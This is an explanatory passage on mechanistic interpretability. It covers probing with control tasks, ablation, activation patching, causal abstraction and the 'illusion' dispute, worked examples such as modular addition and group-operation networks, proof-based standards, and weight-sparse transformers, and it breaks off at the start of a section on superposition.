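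In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights don't explain a model's predictions, although they look like more direct evidence because the network computes them itself. They studied classifiers of an older design than the transformer, which read text word by word and had a layer of attention on top. The attention weights agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as the effect of leaving it out. They also shuffled the weights, or searched for very different ones, and often got almost the same prediction. They reasoned that if many sets of weights lead to the same answer, the original set can't be relied on to explain it.

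Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's finding about other measures but not their argument from alternative weights. Training produces a network's attention weights, but Jain and Wallace had changed them separately for each text without finding a network that would produce the altered weights. In one of several tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter made all the attention weights equal. The score on one news dataset fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention hardly mattered there and the dataset was a poor test. The score on hospital records of possible diabetes patients fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

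They then gave the weights to a simpler network that looked at each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, it scored 0.753 with the original weights and 0.404 with equal ones. It scored 0.503 with weights from a rival network, which they had trained to make similar predictions while attending to different words. The original weights evidently contained information about which words mattered. On a dataset about anaemia, however, the rival's weights did as well as the originals.

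The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions did not produce a general answer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites later work arguing that the value of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task. Even in a transformer, attention weights don't show what information moves between tokens or whether later layers use it.

### Probing

To build a probe, a researcher collects labelled inputs, such as words marked with their part of speech, and records the network's activations at one layer. They train a simple classifier to predict the labels from the activations and then measure its accuracy on new inputs.

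High accuracy is ambiguous, because the classifier may have learned the task without much help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a comparison. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, chosen from the same 45 tags as the real task, and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one. These are some of their results for ELMo, an early language model:

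| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes have almost identical accuracy on the real task. But the largest one can memorise nearly anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer.

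Random tags are not a perfect control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe, which scored 74.48% on them even though other evidence suggested it was the most selective probe in the comparison. The paper attributes this conflict to the mistaken assumption that success on random tags must come entirely from the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be transmitted to someone who already has the activations, which accounts for both the final accuracy and how hard the property is to extract.

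Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, presents selectivity as the check on probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to newer language models. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed this control.

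A selective probe shows that the information is available in the activations, but the network may not use it. A network with three hidden neurons, from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, makes the difference plain. For an input x, its hidden activations and its output are

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

A probe could read x from h₁ without error. But h₁ has a weight of zero, so it never affects the output.

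### Ablation

To find out whether the network uses a component, a researcher has to intervene. In an ablation, the researcher records the network's score on a task, sets the component's activation to a neutral value, and runs the same inputs again. In the three-neuron network, setting h₁ to zero doesn't change any output, while setting h₃ to zero makes every output zero.

If replacing a component's activation lowers the score, this shows that the network depends on the component, at least for that replacement value. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is about 10 on every input and later layers rely on that constant. Setting the activation to zero could ruin the output even though the neuron carries no information about the input, while setting it to its average would do almost no harm. Researchers may also substitute the activation from a different input, which keeps the value within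 its normal range.

A component may still matter even if removing it doesn't lower the score. Hu and colleagues point to experiments in which later components partly compensated for the loss of an attention head, by an amount that varied with the input. They compare this to work on zebra finches, in which briefly silencing one brain region stopped a bird from singing, but birds recovered their song after permanent damage to the region. The brief silencing had also disrupted other circuits, so its effect did not reveal the region's own function.

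Researchers can also ablate a direction, often one that a probe has found. The probes in *Refit the Probe* (2026) read parity (whether a count is odd or even) from small networks with at least 99.97% accuracy, while control probes stayed at chance. Yet, according to the paper's subtitle, single-direction ablation "is not a necessity test". For example, if two neurons both carry a property and the probe reads only the first, removing the probe's direction leaves a full copy in the second. The old probe will fail, but a newly trained one will succeed, and the rest of the network may too.

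### Activation patching

Makelov and colleagues illustrate activation patching with landmarks:

1. Run the model on a clean input, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activation of one component.
2. Run it on a corrupted input, "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run the corrupted input again, but with the saved activation in place of the component's own.

If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions or where it is. To measure partial success, the researcher can use the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", and calculate

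normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the difference is 3 on the clean run, −1 on the corrupted run and 2 after patching. The effect is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75, so the patch has moved the difference three-quarters of the way back to its clean value. An effect of 0 means no change and 1 means full restoration, though the effect can fall outside this range.

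Effects don't have to add up to one. Several components can each have an effect of 0.75, so that figure doesn't mean a component is responsible for 75% of the output. The effect also depends on the direction of the patch. For example, an output might be 1 if either of two components is on, with both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run. Patching one clean component into the corrupted run restores the output completely, for an effect of 1. Patching one corrupted component into the clean run does nothing, because the other component is still on. If the output needs both components, the results are reversed. Someone who ran only one of these experiments could easily misjudge the component's importance.

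A successful patch shows that the component can affect the network's output in this setting, but not what the component does with its own inputs. For example, a component that computes a landmark's location and one that only passes it on could have the same effect.

### Steering

To steer a model, a researcher chooses a direction and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs. The direction is often the difference between the average activations on two sets of inputs, such as polite and rude messages. If adding it makes the model's replies more polite, the researcher has found a way to control politeness.

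Making a model more polite by adding a direction to its activations may be all a developer needs, but it is weak evidence about how the model produces politeness on its own. In the three-neuron network, h₂ is zero on every input. Adding 1 to it raises the output by 2, so h₂ can control the output, but the network never uses it. To argue that a model ordinarily uses a direction, a researcher also has to show that the direction's strength varies on normal inputs and that changes within that range affect the output.

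### Standards for a circuit

Researchers often combine the results of ablation and patching to identify a circuit, a set of components and connections that they believe carries out a task. Three standards apply to a proposed circuit. Below, C is the circuit, M is the whole model, and K is any set of parts of the circuit.

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit does what the model does. With everything outside C ablated, the score should be close to that of M.
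- **Completeness:** the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. If the researcher removes the same parts K from both C and M, their scores should still be close.
- **Minimality:** the circuit has no idle parts. For each part there should be some K such that, once K is gone, removing the part as well changes the score.

Faithfulness alone is not enough, because a circuit can be faithful without being complete. If a model needs only one of two components to give the right output, a circuit with just the first component also gives the right output, so it is faithful. It is incomplete because removing that component breaks the circuit but not the model, which still has the second. A circuit with both components is complete. It is also minimal, because either component becomes essential once the other is removed.

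### Causal abstraction

A circuit shows where a computation happens, but researchers still have to identify the computation. Causal abstraction tests a proposed algorithm by making corresponding swaps of internal states within the algorithm and within the network, then checking whether both respond the same way.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with two pairs of items. The answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and then compares the results.

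Suppose the base input is circle, circle, square, triangle. The left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "no". In a second input, star, circle, square, square, the left pair doesn't match. If we run the algorithm on the base input but use the left pair's result from the second input, neither pair counts as matching and the answer becomes "yes". To make the same swap in the network, the researcher runs it on the second input, saves the activations that supposedly represent the left pair's result, and inserts them while the network processes the base input. If the network also outputs "yes", its behavior is consistent with the algorithm on this swap.

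Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of activation swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. The relevant activations may be spread over many neurons, so distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to learn which directions to swap. A score of 100% means that the network matched the algorithm on every swap tested, but it doesn't rule out other algorithms that predict the same responses.

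### Can a patch create the path it seems to find?

Makelov and colleagues warn that a learned direction can pass a patching test for the wrong reason. In their three-neuron network, suppose the input is 1 and we patch in the activations for an input of 5, but only along the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden activations go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The patch gives the output expected for an input of 5 by using the difference in h₁ to make h₂ nonzero, which opens a path that the network doesn't otherwise use. Since h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ is always zero without the patch, passing the test doesn't show that the network stores its input along this direction.

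They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. They looked for a direction that carries the order of the names and measured how far patching it reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one, with 100% meaning that no lead remained.

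| What they patched | Reduction in the lead | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP block in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| A learned direction in that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

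The disconnected part of a direction is the part that cannot affect later computation. If the direction is genuine, removing this part should make little difference. Removing it made little difference in the residual stream but eliminated most of the effect in the MLP block, where patching the whole block had not helped.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about distributed representations. They also consider the evidence weak. The direction in the MLP block changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The preferred answer's lead can halve without the answer changing, as when its probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that several components often share one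 signal, so three with effects of this size could together change the answer.

Wu and colleagues also use the three-neuron network to argue against the test. When they remove the disconnected part of the direction for h₃, which is supposed to be the genuine carrier of the signal, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. By this standard, h₃ would be an illusion too. However, the output is 1.8 because the remaining direction was left at its shortened length. Patching uses a direction of length one, and rescaling the remaining direction to that length brings the output back to 5. The same correction restores the effect of the supposedly illusory direction, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the directions' roles.

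GPT-2 is the better test case, and the two groups mostly agree about it. In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues got an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. A learned direction deserves more trust if patching the whole component also works and if the effect remains after the disconnected part of the direction is removed. Wu and colleagues also recommend learning a direction from many examples and testing it on others. They criticise another experiment, in which Makelov's group learned a direction from a single pair of facts, because such a direction may only return one memorised answer.

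### One network, many explanations

Even a flawless test result may not single out one explanation. The distance example had two networks with the same behaviour and different mechanisms. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the reverse, a single network that fits many mechanisms. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic, including

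(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)

(x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

The network was small enough to check exhaustively. A search for circuits found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. The neurons in each circuit could be labeled as logic gates, consistently with their activations, in about 536 ways on average, or more than 45,000 in total. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including mappings for both algorithms.

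There are probably so many explanations partly because XOR has only four possible inputs, which leaves many ways to sort a neuron's few levels of activation into 0 and 1. Some of the 85 circuits must also overlap heavily, since the full network is one of them and contains the rest. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when the network had to compute several logical functions at once, but it did not keep falling beyond four functions.

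Nobody can search a large language model this completely, so it is unclear how far the result applies to such models. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable analysis choices and got circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

Sutter and colleagues proved a more general result about causal abstraction, which requires a map from a network's activations to the variables of an algorithm. If the map can be any reversible function, however complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. The two main assumptions are that each layer retains enough information to identify the input, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activations that would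 produce it. An unrestricted map can then recover the input, compute the algorithm's output after a swap, and set the activations so that the network produces that output. Because the map itself can carry out the algorithm's computation, the match reveals nothing about the network.

They tested how far this happens in practice with a flexible but learnable map. On the task with two names, the map reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. It also matched the algorithm to trained models that were too small to do the task, though less accurately. The theorem only shows that a suitable map exists, and finding one can be hard. On the task with two pairs, one odd algorithm stayed at about 50% whatever map they used.

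### Proposed restrictions

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps, which in practice means looking for variables along directions. Sutter and colleagues found that the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed a model's own progress on the task with two names, while complicated maps were nearly 100% accurate from the start. But the restriction assumes that networks store information along directions, so it can't test that assumption. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), there was no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks do. The linear restriction is therefore a reasonable default for large models, but further evidence could overturn it.

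Testing on new material is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained their complicated map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, apparently because it had memorised facts about particular names. It also takes little extra work to run the same analysis on a network with random weights, as was done for saliency maps. If the method finds the algorithm there too, the original finding has little value.

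Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. They also favour judging explanations by several criteria together, because a false explanation is less likely to meet them all.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, start from an easier question, which is whether two models share an explanation, whatever it may be. They make variants of each model by altering components that don't matter for the task. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model. Each round gives one point for each model that is at least as close to its own variant. With s points after n rounds, they calculate

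congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If each model is always closer to its own variant, s is 2n and the congruity is 0. If this happens half the time, s is n and the congruity is 1, because the activations give no way to tell the models apart.

They tried this on 600 models built to use six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Models with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, but only 0.01 between those and the two that count. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models and a family called Pythia use different circuits for the task with two names. Congruity on that task was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger relative. But the method requires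 knowing which components don't matter, so for real models, any mistakes in the circuits carry over to its results.

Hu and colleagues propose that researchers state what a component does before they intervene, and derive predictions that competing accounts don't share. In their example from mice, both halves of a brain region are active while the animal prepares a movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover in time for the movement. Neither experiment alone would have shown that each half can sustain the plan and restore the other. The equivalent for a network would be to ablate components separately and together, and to record intermediate activations as well as the output.

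Some researchers recommend repeating an analysis on networks trained from different random starting weights, and describing the networks at a different level if the details vary between them. In some language models, the algorithm stays much the same during training and across model sizes, while the components that carry it out change. A claim about the algorithm would then be well supported even if a claim about a particular attention head was not.

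Some rival explanations may remain after all of this. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use whichever explanation is most convenient, but someone who wants to know which algorithm it actually uses may have to accept more than one answer.

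## Has any network been understood completely?

Researchers have claimed to explain a few networks completely, all of them small and trained on mathematical tasks with known answers. These should be the easiest networks to explain, because researchers can check every possible input. Even so, later work has corrected or extended several of the claims.

### Addition on a circle

The best-known case is addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network, whose dimensions imply about 226,000 weights, eventually added nearly all the other pairs correctly.

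The network treats each number as a point on a circle. For a number a, it computes the point's horizontal and vertical positions, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how far around the circle the point moves when a goes up by one. The attention heads and neurons then combine the positions of a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

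cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This adds the two angles. The last set of weights gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

The method is easier to follow modulo 5 with k = 1, where each step is a fifth of a turn, or 72 degrees. To add 3 and 4, the network would combine the angles 216 and 288 degrees:

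cosine of the sum = (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81

sine of the sum = (−0.59 × 0.31) + (−0.81 × −0.95) = 0.59

Those are the coordinates of the point at 144 degrees, which is where the number 2 sits. The scores agree:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(2π(7 − c)/5) | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With 113 numbers on the circle, one frequency separates the candidates poorly. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, which scores 1. The network separates them better by adding the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores only about 1.4.

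### How well the account fits

Nanda and colleagues noticed regular waves in the weights and activations, then tested whether the network depends on them. They replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with the trigonometric formulas that fitted them, which raised the loss by 3%. Removing everything from the logits except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Both changes are tiny in absolute terms, because the loss was only 0.00000024 to begin with. They got stronger evidence from the reverse experiment, in which removing the ten directions in the neurons' output that carry the sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27. That is worse than the 4.73 for treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

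This is strong evidence, but the formulas leave some of the network unexplained. They fit the other 79 neurons less well, and the formula for the logits accounts for 95% of their variation.

The account also helped explain how the network learned. It memorised its training examples early, did badly on other pairs for thousands of passes through the data, and then improved suddenly after about 10,000 passes, a pattern researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network could do at each stage using only the five frequencies, and found that the circular method had been developing since about pass 1,400, well before the sudden improvement. That improvement came when training, which penalised large weights, removed the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when this would happen.

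Researchers are still working out why training finds this method. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an explanation for a simpler network with two layers and no attention. More generally, Simon and colleagues point to idealised settings, such as networks with no ReLU or similar function, as the ones where simple mathematics fully describes learning.

### Clocks and pizzas

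Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change in design can lead to a different algorithm for the same task. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used the method above, which they call the clock. In another, they fixed the attention heads to give every token equal weight. This network also arranged the numbers in circles, but it did not add the angles.

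It took the midpoint between the two points instead. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. They call this the pizza, because the lines divide the circle into slices. It needs only absolute values, which relu neurons can easily supply, whereas the clock needs to multiply one input by the other, which attention makes possible. Its score for an answer is

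|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and the second is the clock's score. Modulo 5, the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both 3 + 4 and 3 + 0, while the pizza gives it 0.81 for 3 + 4 and 0.31 for 3 + 0. The pizza method fails completely when the two numbers are directly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the pairs have different sums. Networks can reduce such errors by combining several circles.

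When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. If they had tested only the clock formula, they might have taken 75% as rough confirmation of it.

The algorithm a network learned depended on its width and on how much the researchers let attention vary. Some networks seemed to mix the two algorithms, and many used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles by the researchers' strict criterion, and the share was between 6% and 12% among those with two to four layers. The others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. They had varied the strength of attention at random, so these shares may not hold for ordinary transformers.

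The account of the original network still holds, since the standard transformer did use the clock, but an account of one network may not transfer to another that does the same task equally well. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single, more abstract algorithm behind the different circuits. If that is right, the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm, and whether networks "learn the same thing" depends on the level of description.

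### A dispute about shuffles

A second dispute is more awkward, because two research teams studied the same kind of network and came to different conclusions. The network was given two shuffles of five items and had to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 shuffles of five items, and they form a mathematical group, as the numbers modulo 113 do under addition.

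In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network represents each of the two shuffles as a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the matrices, and compares the result with each possible answer. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number.

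Researchers found neurons that check simple facts about the combined shuffle. For example, a neuron might check whether the item in place 1 ends up in place 5. One input to the neuron is a number that depends on where the first shuffle puts the item. The other input has the opposite sign and depends on which place's item the second shuffle moves to place 5. The inputs add up to zero exactly when these two places are the same, which is when the item ends up in place 5. There are 25 such facts for five items, and together they identify the combined shuffle.

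Relu also turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with reversed signs to detect those cases. The pair then computes an absolute difference, as network A did in the distance example.

Stander and colleagues used this to test the two accounts against each other. If the neurons detect whether two numbers cancel, then replacing relu with the absolute value should help, because each neuron would respond to both kinds of mismatch. With that change, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, which the matrix account does not predict. Flipping the sign of one shuffle's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while flipping both left it at 100%, as Stander and colleagues' account predicts.

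Most of the earlier evidence fitted the new account too. For example, the logits correlated with a quantity calculated from the matrices, and a network that counts such facts would produce the same correlation. Stander and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly.

They also wrote that they had completely reverse engineered the networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argued that both accounts had "left much internal structure unrevealed" and offered a third that combines them. This third account fits a large fraction of the networks it was tried on, but it does not fit many of the rest.

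This history is a good reason to distrust unqualified claims that a network is "understood". Several explanations can fit one network even after careful tests. In this case, the researchers had every input available, a century of relevant mathematics and a network with only one hidden layer, yet they missed structure that others later found. A claim of understanding is easier to assess if it specifies the network and inputs it covers and quantifies what remains unexplained.

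### Proofs as a standard

One way to get such a figure is to see what an explanation lets someone prove. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time.

The attention head gives larger numbers a larger share of its attention and copies whatever it attends to. On average, raising a number by one multiplies its share, relative to the others, by about 3.4. For the input 60, 62, 63, 10, the shares would be roughly 2%, 22%, 76% and almost nothing, so the network would output 63.

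To prove that a model is accurate without any understanding of it, one can run it on all 16.8 million inputs. Someone who understands the mechanism can cover many inputs with one argument. Suppose the understood part of the model puts the right answer ahead by 5, and the rest could change this lead by at most 3. The answer is then right whatever the rest does. If the rest could change the lead by 6, the proof has to count those inputs as wrong, even if the model gets them right. The result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy:

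| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| Treat the model's main paths separately | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Use it with a cruder treatment of attention | 31.6% | 2 million | 4,000 |

The unexplained dimensions are the numbers someone would still need, given the explanation, to describe the model fully. Proofs that left fewer of them tended to be shorter. Length should be judged together with the guarantee, since an empty proof is the shortest of all but guarantees only 0% accuracy. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues got better guarantees for models that matched the explanation more closely.

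The drop from 95.3% to 70.2% comes from small irregularities that the explanation leaves out. In practice these mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination, which grows with every step of the calculation. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such irregularities cancel. If so, this kind of proof could fail for a large network even if someone understood everything important about the network. They also learned nothing qualitatively new about their models from the proofs.

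*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) nevertheless recommends the method for judging mechanistic explanations from any source, because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. The third account of the shuffle networks used it this way. When the authors could not obtain a guarantee, they often found that the network did not fit their explanation.

### Competing with sampling

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, has since adopted a standard that drops the worst-case assumption. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) proposes that researchers who understand a network should be able to estimate its average loss from the weights alone, at least as accurately as the usual method of running it on random inputs, given the same amount of computation.

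Network A is an example. If x and y are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average of its output over 100 pairs is typically off by about 0.02. Someone who knows that the network computes the distance between x and y can work out that the true average is exactly one third. Understanding the network could have the greatest advantage over sampling when failures are rare. A million random inputs will probably miss a failure that happens once in a billion. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the aim of inferring how often such failures occur without having seen one.

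An explanation can meet this standard even if no person can understand it. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard to read, as long as an algorithm can use it. This differs from most of what people have meant by interpretability, though *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, presents the idea as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

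Progress so far has been on networks that are untrained or very small. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports better estimates than sampling for wide networks whose weights are still random. The center's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, offers trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights as test cases, with tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. According to 4o4-ai's summary of the release, also titled *AlgZoo*, the largest network that the center's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights.

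The gap between that figure and the 226,000 weights of the addition network reflects different standards of understanding. Nanda and colleagues described the algorithm but left some neurons and some variation in the logits unexplained. The Center's researchers want an account good enough to predict a model's errors as well. They mention the work on modular addition and group operations as earlier attempts at full understanding, but *AlgZoo* says the field is not close to achieving it for their models.

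### Training networks to be simpler

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with models that predict Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with ordinary dense matrices and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

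Researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices between two continuations of a piece of code. They searched for the smallest circuit that could still do each task when everything else was frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on the circuit's task.

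One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes (neurons and other single-number channels) and 9 connections:

1. One neuron is positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.
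4. The copied value raises the logit of the matching mark.

A circuit for closing nested lists estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the tokens so far. Suppose an opening bracket counts as 1 and everything else as 0. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1, while a nested list with two in 40 tokens averages 0.05, so the nested list gets the lower depth estimate. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would make mistakes on very long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes.

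This is a better test than most because the explanation predicted a mistake that nobody had looked for, but it covers only one behaviour. The researchers chose three circuits to study by hand, partly because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They were less sure of the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, and some nodes in the models still had more than one role.

At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it worse at predicting code. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model with the same performance, both in training and in use. Larger sparse models offer a better balance between performance and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce a competitive model.

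The researchers therefore tried connecting a sparse model to an existing dense one, using learned maps that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second attempt on a different task had a weaker effect.

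*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The paper also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable, which makes the overall share look large. The share of nonzero weights explained is the better measure, because only those weights contribute to the network's computation. Explaining them one at a time still doesn't explain how they combine.

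### The distance to deployed models

Here is how these networks compare with Moonshot AI's large open model:

| Network | Weights | Task | What researchers can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest mostly understood AlgZoo model | 32 | A simple algorithm | More or less everything |
| Largest of four numbers | About 8,300 | Picking one of 64 numbers | The algorithm, with a guaranteed accuracy |
| Modular addition | About 226,000 | Choosing one of 113 answers | The algorithm and most of the variation in the logits |
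| Weight-sparse transformers | Up to tens of millions that are not zero | Predicting Python code | Circuits for a few simple choices |
| Moonshot AI's open model | 2.8 trillion | Open-ended text | No complete account |

Moonshot's model has about 12 million times as many weights as the addition network. The difference in the number of possible inputs is even larger. Moonshot's model has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, so there are more than 600 billion billion possible inputs of just four tokens, compared with 16.8 million for the model that picks the largest of four numbers.

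The tasks also differ in kind. Researchers studying modular addition know what function the network should compute and can describe it with long-established mathematics, but nobody has a formula for the right reply to a question. Gao and colleagues hope that circuits like theirs recur in larger models, which would give researchers patterns to look for, but they acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

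## Why did researchers turn from neurons to learned features, and what did they find?

Researchers looked for a better unit of description than the neuron because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If we know only that this neuron is active, we know little about the input. The search for better units was guided mainly by a hypothesis about why neurons are polysemantic.

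### Superposition

A feature is roughly a property such as "this text is in Arabic". According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions.

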